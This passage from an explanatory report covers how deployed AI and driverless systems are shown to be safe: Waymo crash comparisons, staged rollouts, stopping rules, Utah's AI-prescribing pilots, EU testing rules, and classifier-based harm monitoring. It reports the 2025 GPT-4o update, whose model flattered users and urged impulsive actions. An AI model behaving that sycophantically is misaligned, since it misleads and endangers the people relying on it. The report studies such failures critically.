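The 2024 rate of 1.19 would give 3.2. Potter (2026) reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, which would give 2.8. The comparison is rough because the national rate counts deaths per mile instead of vehicles in fatal crashes, and because it covers country roads and freeways, while Waymo's benchmarks leave freeways out.

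If Waymo's cars were as deadly as the average human driver, they would have a 5% chance of covering this distance with no deaths, a 20% chance of at most one and a 42% chance of at most two. Having no deaths would therefore only just establish with 95% confidence that the cars are less deadly, as the 275-million-mile calculation implies, and a single death would put the result below that threshold.

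Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference from the human death rate. Only three of the crashes it has classified involved serious injury or worse, so at most three were fatal. That is compatible with a death rate far below the human one, or equal to it.

Waymo also offers evidence from simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it can't reveal kinds that only a driverless car would cause, because a human driver started every crash in the sample.

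### How well the comparison stands up

One criticism is that Waymo inflates the human crash rate. The company raises its injury benchmark to account for unreported crashes, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. The correction is reasonable, but without it the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The main conclusion still holds, because Waymo does not correct the other two benchmarks and an airbag deployment is hard to overlook. However, in September, Waymo (2026) announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, which is too strong a claim because 841 is an estimate, not a minimum, and would be about 510 without the correction.

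Empty cars also lower the injury figures for driverless vehicles. Jang found nobody inside the vehicle in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones, but the driverless share rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars thus explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't account for the whole result, but it doesn't show a passenger's risk per ride, which should be measured over miles with someone in the car.

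The company's part in the analysis is a fair reason for suspicion, and other researchers have now repeated the comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is by researchers who work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They read the narrative in each federal crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. That rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

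The close agreement on injuries makes it unlikely that Waymo's choice of method produced the result. Both analyses still rely on Waymo's mileage data. Jang's analysis doesn't, because it compares only the mix of crash types, but it therefore can't show how often a fleet crashes. It also found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another car's path were underrepresented among driverless vehicles.

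Some critics accept the numbers but object to the baseline. The human average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls being safer than that "an unlivable standard". A sober, attentive driver would be a more demanding comparison, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober. Professional drivers are another possible baseline. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless crash rates in San Francisco with those of human ride-hail drivers, although Waymo says that public data on such drivers are still too limited to cover a wide range of outcomes. Where a stricter baseline does exist, using it has made little difference to the results. In an insurance study of 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers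 overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models.

Waymo says its comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is enough. It makes that claim in its safety case, which has to justify each release beforehand.

### Failures that an average hides

In autumn 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times since the start of term. Some of these incidents came after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them, and in December the company issued a recall to correct the fault. A crash rate counts such an incident only if the car hits a child. This risk should instead be measured by illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, rather than per mile, and compared with how often human drivers pass illegally in the same situation.

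Other harms are missing from the figures because the taxi touches nothing. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even when somebody alleges that the car contributed. Waymo excludes them to match police records, which do not count such vehicles either, but the comparison therefore omits injuries to drivers who hit each other while swerving around a stalled taxi.

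Even harms that are counted in the total can go unnoticed. If Waymo's cars had caused two more serious crashes of a kind that no human driver would cause, the reduction in serious crashes would still be 91%. Many people would accept that trade, but the people newly at risk may not be the ones who benefit, and other road users never agreed to it. A claim that a fleet causes less harm in total therefore needs a separate list of the fleet's unusual failures, with someone responsible for each.

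### What mandatory reports add, and what they leave out

Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was operating within 30 seconds of the impact. Without it, the public would know only about crashes that companies chose to disclose or journalists found. But the order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive, and IIHS wrote in July 2026 that only Waymo provides its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, but without mileage it could not calculate a rate for either company.

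Crash reports need a lot of work before anyone can compare them. Jang reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 distinct crashes. Waymo and Cruise recorded driverless operation differently, so the obvious method of selecting driverless crashes in 2021–2024 found 455 of Waymo's and only one from any other company. Towing was a misleading sign of severity because companies tow any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage.

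The companies write the narratives, which matter most for working out what went wrong. When a report named a police agency, 46% of the narratives didn't mention it and made the crash sound too minor to report. Jang used a language model to code the narratives, and its coding tended to follow the companies' framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model coded it that way in only seven. Teoh and colleagues coded their narratives by hand, which they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

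An incomplete crash report can hide a serious fault. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about twenty feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and in 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report. The omission did not change the crash count, since either version describes one serious crash that another driver began. But it concealed what engineers and regulators most needed to know, that the car had moved off with a person underneath it.

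Companies can also withhold details lawfully. Tesla asked NHTSA to treat the narratives of its 2025 robotaxi crashes in Austin as confidential business information, so the public file showed that a crash had happened but not how. An outsider could not apply the IIHS method to such a report and, without mileage figures like Waymo's, could not calculate a comparable crash rate either. NHTSA removed the postcode from its form in June 2025 and restored it that September, leaving a gap in the location data researchers need to match crashes to roads. In The Machine Record's copy of a report on an Atlanta crash in October 2026, the day and street names are blanked out. NHTSA also raised the damage threshold for reporting in 2025. This brought the reports closer to what human drivers must tell the police, but a later fall in filings is not by itself evidence that the cars are safer.

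### Trying the method on chatbots

A company trying to make the same kind of claim about a chatbot would have trouble with every number in the formula. It is easy to tell whether an airbag deployed, but a chatbot's bad advice may harm someone weeks later, and that person may never connect the harm to the advice. Careful reviewers can also disagree about whether a conversation worsened a user's distress or only showed distress that was already there.

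The right unit of exposure is also unclear. Conversations are easy to count, but if harm builds up over months of daily use, the number of heavy users matters more. A company could then halve its harm rate per conversation by attracting millions of people who ask for recipes, without making anyone safer.

There is also no agreed baseline for the chatbot. Without it, some users would have called a doctor, some would have searched the web and some would have done nothing, and nobody knows the proportions. The triage assistant is easier to judge, because the clinic can define the error, count the urgent patients and ask what its nurses would have done. A similar comparison might be possible for a general chatbot on one narrow task at a time, but the result would not extend to its other uses.

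## Releasing in stages, stopping and withdrawing

A clean record and a fair comparison both require a lot of use, and users bear the risk in the meantime. Companies limit that risk by releasing a system in stages, each exposing more people than the last, and by stopping if a stage goes badly. The clinic could introduce its triage assistant in four stages.

The clinic could begin by running the assistant in what engineers call shadow mode. A computer stores the assistant's recommendation for each patient, but the nurse decides without seeing it. The clinic can then count how often the assistant would have sent home someone who turned out to have a heart attack, without its advice putting that person at risk. The clinic can't find out how nurses or patients would react to the advice, and it learns little about longer conversations because the assistant can't ask its own questions. A driving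 program that runs silently while a human drives has the same limitation. If the program would have turned but the driver goes straight, the test can't show how the program would have driven after the turn.

Next, the clinic could use the assistant with a small share of patients, say one in a hundred picked at random. The other 99 provide a baseline from the same weeks and flu season, which avoids most of the matching problems in the Waymo comparisons. Software companies call this an A/B test. It will reveal common faults, but probably not rare ones, and a trial lasting a week will miss harm that builds up over months. A small trial also can't reveal effects that appear only when nearly everyone uses the system, such as an emergency department filling with people who didn't need to come.

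In a supervised pilot, a nurse checks every recommendation the assistant makes. Checking before the patient hears it can prevent harm, but the outcomes then reflect the nurse's work as well as the assistant's. Checking afterwards shows the clinic the effects of unsupervised advice, but a few patients may act on bad advice before the nurse reviews it.

Wider release reveals rare faults and exposes the system to unusual patients and people who try to misuse it. It also removes the baseline for comparison, unless the clinic keeps some patients on the old process.

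### How much harm a slow stop allows

Suppose a chatbot handles a million uses a day, and an update causes one harm in every 10,000 uses. The number of harms before the company stops is

uses per day × harm rate × days until the stop.

If the company takes four days to detect the fault and withdraw the update, the fault would cause 1,000,000 uses a day × 1/10,000 harms per use × 4 days = 400 harms. Releasing the update to 1% of users would cut this to one harm a day. But by the rule of three, the company would then need about 30,000 uses, or three days, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm.

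The table shows the same trade-off for other shares, assuming that staff recognise the first case immediately and then take four days to investigate and withdraw the update.

| Share of users | Uses per day | Time for a 95% chance of at least one case | Harms in the four days after the first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 43 minutes | 400 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 7 hours | 40 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3 days | 4 |
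| 0.1% | 1,000 | 30 days | 0.4 |

On average, the first harm comes after 10,000 uses, whatever share of users has the update, so a smaller release doesn't prevent it. A smaller release does reduce the harm that continues while the company works out what happened. Starting with 1% of users instead of all of them prevents 396 of those later harms, with a delay of about three days. Starting with 0.1% prevents three or four more, with a delay of about a month. A company that could withdraw an update within an hour would have less reason to start small, since even a full release would cause only about four more harms in that hour.

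Small releases are poor at detecting rare harms. If the update harms one user in a million, a 1% release must run for 300 days to have a 95% chance of producing at least one case, and a company that expands after a week has a 7% chance of having seen one. Harms that people overlook also take longer to detect. At the original rate of one in 10,000, if staff recognise only one case in twenty, the wait grows from three days to sixty.

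The speed of expansion matters too. If an update went to everyone after three clean days at 1%, it would pass five times its previous use in less than four hours, so the confidence horizon could run out before anyone had read the first complaints. Three days each at 1%, 5% and 25% would keep the use in each stage to at most five times the use before it, and the update would still reach everyone after nine days.

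### Stopping rules and repeated looks

A stopping rule states what the company will measure, what result will stop the release, and who must act on it. The company should set the rule before the release, because people who have spent months on an update can easily find reasons to dismiss a bad result. The clinic's rule might be to return to nurse-only triage if even one patient is wrongly sent home with a life-threatening condition, or if nurses overrule significantly more recommendations than they did in shadow mode.

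The first of these triggers needs no statistics, but the second produces more false alarms if the team tests for it repeatedly. Suppose an update is exactly as safe as the version before it. A team that compares the two once, at the usual 5% significance threshold, has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the team repeats the test after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. With ten batches it is about 19%.

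Repeated checks can raise false alarms, which waste time, but they are more dangerous when a good result allows the company to expand. Suppose doctors would agree with 90% of a system's recommendations in the long run, but the system needs 95% to move to the next stage. If the company checks once, after 100 patients, the system has a 6% chance of passing. If the company checks after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 patients and moves on at the first pass, the chance is 45%. Most of the increase comes from the first check, where the system passes if doctors disagree with at most one of 20 recommendations.

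The rule should therefore fix the number of cases and the timing of the checks as well as the threshold. A team that checks five times can keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5% by using a threshold of about 1.6% at each check. If a missed harm would be severe, a company may reasonably accept more false alarms than that from a rule that only stops a release.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

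In October 2026, Utah began a pilot with most of these parts. The company Nolla Health uses AI to assess a patient's facial photographs and questionnaire answers and issue a first prescription for mild to moderate acne. The system can choose only from approved creams and other skin treatments. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

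ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, physicians review a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or a referral to a doctor. The state's own page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, also gives weekly reviews followed by monthly samples, but ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

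An earlier Utah pilot, by the company Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The table gives its original stages from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). If a stage has no serious errors, the percentage in brackets is the highest serious error rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

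| Physicians' role | Nolla, new acne prescriptions | Doctronic, renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every prescription first | 100 patients (3%) | 250 patients (1.2%) |
| Review every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients (0.6%) | Next 1,000 patients (0.3%) |
| Review a sample each month | 10% | 5–10% |

A rate of 0.6% would mean six serious errors in every thousand prescriptions, which would be high for an acne cream. These stages can catch a system that is plainly bad, but they can't establish that serious errors are rare. A system that made a serious error with one patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 patients without one.

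To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. In the first stage, a lack of adverse events is weak evidence that the AI is safe, because two physicians have removed any dangerous prescription they noticed. Their rate of agreement with the AI is stronger evidence, although 95 agreements in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 89% to 98%. The seriousness of the disagreements also matters.

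The state also requires the system to miss no "hard stops", which are rules that block patients such as minors and pregnant women. Only patients who should trigger a rule can test it. If one patient in twenty should be blocked (an invented share), 100 patients would include only five such cases, and a system that handled all five correctly could still miss up to 45% of such cases in general. Engineers can test the rules more thoroughly on a computer. But if a pregnant patient skips the pregnancy question or answers it wrongly, the mistake might not show up in either the computer test or the agreement rate.

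How the state defines agreement can decide whether a system passes. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports early Doctronic results in which physicians agreed with 91% of renewal decisions, rising to 97% after a second physician's review. With a 95% threshold, the system would pass only if the second figure were used. The reviewers' independence also matters. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is also on the physician team overseeing its pilot. The state says that outside auditors and academic organisations also review decision records, which should reduce this problem if they see enough of the records.

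The Doctronic pilot has already led the state to change one of its thresholds. At first, the system could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, which might have come mostly from a few common drugs. Now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own. This is sensible because a good record with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence that the system will handle antidepressants well.

Utah's rule for stopping is stricter than its rules for advancing. A company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. The rule works only if somebody notices the event. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, so a bad reaction has a fair chance of being noticed. But in the final stage, a wrong prescription that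 causes no complaint has only a one-in-ten chance of being reviewed.

People outside a pilot may also want to stop it for reasons its rules don't cover. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in a letter on 20 April 2026. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and physicians were still authorising every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. No agreed trigger had therefore been met. The board could only advise the state, which can end a pilot at any time and for any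 reason.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models at the time, with a small share of users, but the model it then released to everyone was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

Before its release, the update did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on stored test questions, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process did not test for it. The company gave more weight to the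 users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

A larger trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and users sometimes give higher ratings to more agreeable answers. The company's A/B tests use the same kind of rating, among other measures. Flattery could therefore be rated well in both training and testing, and adding more users might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

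OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. The company watched early use, internal signals and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began a rollback, replacing the update with an earlier version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. OpenAI therefore needed more than three days to make its first correction and about five to finish, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It did not estimate how many of them the update had harmed.

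Afterwards, OpenAI said that problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a release even when A/B results looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy and planned an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would test them and give direct feedback. OpenAI had not announced this update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

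The most useful of these changes is giving uneasy testers the power to delay a release. Testers were the only part of the process that detected the problem, and OpenAI had no rule for what to do when their judgment conflicted with the numbers.

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

*Article 60* of the EU AI Act makes some of these precautions compulsory for companies that test high-risk systems on people before putting them on the market. It covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act and, since an amendment, some regulated products such as medical devices. The company must write a plan for the test and have the national market surveillance authority approve it. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law forbids this.

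The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Qualified people with the power to act must oversee the test and be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Participants must normally give informed consent.

Article 60 also contains a stopping rule. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. If one occurs, the provider must report it and reduce the danger immediately. If the provider can't reduce the danger, it must suspend the test until it can, or end the test. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if the test ends this way. Authorities can make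 unannounced inspections, and the provider remains liable for any damage.

These rules do more to limit harm than to produce evidence. With five urgent patients a day, the clinic would see about 1,800 in a year of testing. A year without an error would support a claim that the error rate is at most one in 600, but the clinic wants to show one in 5,000. Collecting the required 15,000 urgent patients within the time limit would take about eight similar clinics. Until a patient leaves, a nurse can disregard advice to send them home, but nobody can reverse that advice after a fatal heart attack. To meet the reversibility condition, the clinic would therefore have to keep the nurse's review, so the test would measure the assistant and the nurse together.

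The amended EU AI Act adds a separate route for other regulated products, including cars, trains and aircraft. *Article 60a* lets member states permit real-world tests under their own frameworks, but they must notify the European Commission of those frameworks before using them. The provider and an authority must agree on a test plan. Most of Article 60's conditions still apply, including the time limit, consent, oversight and the duties after a serious incident.

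Article 60a does not carry over the condition that people must be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. The omission makes sense for cars, since nobody can reverse a decision to brake after another car has hit from behind. But it removes a safeguard from tests in which a mistake can kill someone immediately. The frameworks must still ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, so that protection depends heavily on what each country requires instead.

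### The case for learning in public

OpenAI releases systems and learns from their use, a practice it calls iterative deployment. In its account of the GPT-4o failure, the company makes a modest case for this practice. It says that tests cannot predict every issue, and that for subtle or emerging ones, "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". It adds that its evaluations may lag behind what it learns in practice, so it will keep moving quickly to fix problems. Supporters of gradual release also argue that it gives the public and governments time to adapt before more powerful systems arrive.

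The GPT-4o case offers some support for this. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. No laboratory test would have uncovered that change, because it was in how people used the system.

But OpenAI could have learned about the sycophancy itself without involving the public, by testing for flattery before release. It already knew the risk, had research under way on related problems and had testers who were uneasy. The release also wasn't very gradual, since it went from a small trial to everyone in about two days. Public use is a good way to discover harms that nobody had thought of, but that is a poor reason to skip testing for a harm that people had already anticipated.

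OpenAI makes an exception for known frontier risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which it says it tests for extensively before launch.

### What withdrawal cannot undo

A rollback changes only what the system does next. If the clinic switches off its assistant on Friday, a patient who got bad advice on Wednesday may still be at home, waiting for the chest pain to pass. The clinic has to find that patient, so it needs a record of which patients got advice from which version and how to reach them. Nolla would face a similar problem if Utah ended its pilot, because patients would still have the creams.

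The clinic also needs a triage process to go back to. If it has dismissed its triage nurses, switching off the assistant leaves patients with no triage. A software company usually still has the previous version, but that version may contain a security hole that the update fixed. Keeping the old process ready costs money every month, and a manager looking for savings may see it as waste until the clinic needs it.

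A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and give copies to others. The developer can take down its download page, but it can't recall the copies or see what people do with them. In the calculation at the start, the number of days until the model is stopped would have no limit.

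A developer can still proceed in stages before publishing a model's weights, for example by first offering the model only through its own servers. But evidence from that stage would cover only how the model behaves with its safeguards on and with the developer able to block users. Before publishing the weights, the developer also needs to test what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards.

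## Finding harm in logs of use

A company can stop or withdraw a harmful system only after it notices the harm. Nobody can read every conversation with a popular chatbot, so before they act, companies use a pipeline of logging, automatic classification, sampling, human review and estimation, which can lose evidence of harm at any step.

### One conversation in the pipeline

Suppose a man with bipolar disorder tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his lithium and has never felt better. The chatbot congratulates him. For the next week he talks to it every night about a business idea that will make him famous.

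The company's servers log the text, along with the time, his account and the version of the model. The log doesn't record that he has stopped sleeping and taken out a loan. It may also be split across systems, and Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the difficulties of monitoring. If he is using a wellness app built on the chatbot, one company may hold his messages and another his account details.

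Next, a classifier, usually a smaller AI model, checks the conversation for signs of harm. It would probably catch a threat of suicide, because its makers thought of that. Friendly encouragement is harder to catch, especially if the classifier processes one message at a time, without the message about the lithium as context.

The company then chooses a sample for people to read. If it takes only flagged conversations, nobody will read the man's unless the classifier flagged it. If it takes 5,000 at random from a million, his has a one in 200 chance of being read.

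Human reviewers can miss the problem too, because people searching for something rare tend to overlook it when it appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and Caplin (2026) studied it on a platform where people label medical images. One image in five showed abnormal cells, and the experimenters varied the share of abnormal images among the practice images that came with correct answers. They recommend adjusting that share, asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and correcting the responses statistically. A chatbot company could similarly mix known harmful conversations into its reviewers' queue. The effect is likely to be worse for those reviewers, because harm in chat logs is much rarer than one in five.

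Estimation turns the reviewers' findings into a rate for all conversations. The man's case becomes a tiny part of that percentage. If the company publishes the percentage without a margin of error, readers can't tell how uncertain it is.

A company can take some action before it has an estimate. Anthropic runs a classifier that checks active conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm. When it finds them, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. Retraining the model takes longer and mostly protects later users. If the company removed the man's identity from the log to protect his privacy, its staff may be unable to contact him even after they learn exactly what went wrong.

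### A thousand false alarms

When harm is rare, even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and leaves 99.9% of harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). In a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, it will flag 90 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in twelve is correct, and a company that just counted flags would overestimate the number of harmful conversations almost elevenfold.

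If the company knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct for them. Let *p* be the true share of harmful conversations. Flags come from harmful conversations that the classifier catches and harmless ones that it mistakes for harmful, so

flag rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

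In the example, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.0001, which is 100 in a million. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI models that grade other models' output, and estimates the error rates from examples that people have labelled.

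The answer is accurate only if the company knows the specificity extremely well. The table uses the same 1,090 flags throughout and changes only the specificity the company assumes.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated harmful conversations per million |
|---|---|
| 99.91% | 211 |
| 99.90% | 100 |
| 99.89% | −11 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point in the classifier's false-alarm rate can double the estimate or make it negative. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, point out that the formula often gives negative results and treats a test's error rates as certain when they never are. People would have to check about 384,000 harmless conversations to measure this classifier's false-alarm rate to within a hundredth of a point at 95% confidence.

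A weak classifier makes the correction even less stable. The denominator measures how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless conversations, and as it approaches zero, small errors in the numerator produce large errors in the result. If the classifier is equally likely to flag either kind, the denominator is zero and, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the flags contain no information about the true rate.

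*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers a different estimator, called PPI++. It starts from the share of harmful conversations in a sample that people have labelled, and adds

λ × (flag rate in all conversations − flag rate in the labelled sample).

The analyst chooses the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and setting λ to zero ignores the classifier. This avoids dividing by a number close to zero, but it does not solve the problem of rarity, because a random labelled sample of ordinary size will contain hardly any harmful conversations.

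Two 2026 papers seem to disagree about whether uncorrected counts are too high or too low. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that false alarms dominate when violations are rare, so the measured rate is too high. The company behind the paper normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example above, the false-alarm rate is more than nine times that limit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that evaluated customer-transaction agents and recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. The paper concludes that any rate measured with such a judge is a large undercount.

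Both can be right, because missed cases matter more when defects are common and false alarms matter more when defects are rare. The second paper's conclusion holds only if the judge raises few false alarms. Its other warning, about reports of zero defects, holds more generally. The judge reported no defects in one set of conversations, but if a judge misses most defects, a report of zero is almost no evidence of how many there are.

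### Looking for the missed cases

A company can avoid most of the specificity problem by having people read every flagged conversation. At five minutes each, 1,090 conversations take about 90 hours. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm 90 harmful conversations, and dividing that number by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the right total of 100.

But to know that the sensitivity is 0.9, the company has to find harmful conversations that the classifier missed, and there are only ten among almost 999,000 unflagged conversations. Suppose reviewers read 4,000 of these at random and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, the classifier could still have missed about 750 harmful conversations, in which case it would catch only 11% of them overall.

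Sampling more heavily where harm is likely makes better use of reviewers' time. Each sampled conversation then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A company that reads every flagged conversation and 4,000 of the unflagged ones counts each flagged conversation once and each unflagged one about 250 times. The resulting estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. With 96% probability, the 4,000 include none of the ten harmful conversations that were not flagged, and the estimate is 90 when the true total is 100. If they include one, the estimate jumps to 340.

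More precise designs use a score instead of a yes-or-no flag, and take extra samples from conversations that scored just below the threshold for flagging. Sampling only the cases the classifier got wrong would be ideal, but *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that this is impossible because it requires knowing the right answers beforehand.

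*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) illustrates how hard this is in practice. The researchers looked for rule violations in records of AI agents taking tests. For each test, they aimed to have people read 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not. Even with so many flagged transcripts in the sample, they struggled to collect 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the scanner's sensitivity had wide margins of error. Companies can write harmful test conversations to make up for the shortage of real ones, but these may be easier for a classifier to recognise.

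### Clio

Human review also means that strangers read what people have told a chatbot in private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built so that analysts could study conversations without reading them. An AI model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information before analysts see the clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

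To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned them to the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations, no final cluster contained private information. The accuracy result is good evidence that Clio can describe what people commonly talk about. The privacy result is weaker evidence, because the audited run produced far fewer clusters than the thousands that came from a million conversations, and a rare leak could easily not appear in so small a sample.

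Clio is most useful for finding patterns that nobody thought to look for. It found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Anthropic removed the accounts because they were part of a spam operation, though no single conversation broke the rules. Clio also helped the company check its safety classifiers. A model scored how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers looked for clusters where the scores and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They had also wrongly flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. This comparison treats the model's scores as correct, so it can't find harm that both the model and the classifiers miss.

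Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A hundred harmful conversations scattered over a hundred topics would not form a cluster. Conversations with the man who stopped taking lithium would probably end up in a large, unremarkable cluster about starting a business.

Privacy protection makes rare harms harder to find, because the rule that hides small groups also hides those harms. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it therefore switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. That is a reasonable choice for catching spammers, but the strongest privacy claims then apply to the research version of Clio and not to the version used for enforcement.

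The research version also carries some risk. Clio has no formal mathematical guarantee of privacy, and several of its safeguards could fail on the same conversation. Even a summary that identifies nobody may reveal something sensitive about a community. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of summary, gives fifty conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. This protects a person only if the other 49 conversations come from other people. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, which helps, but someone determined could open many accounts. Users may also dislike analysis on this scale, and those who stop confiding in the chatbot will be missing from the evidence.

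### How often conversations show signs of distress

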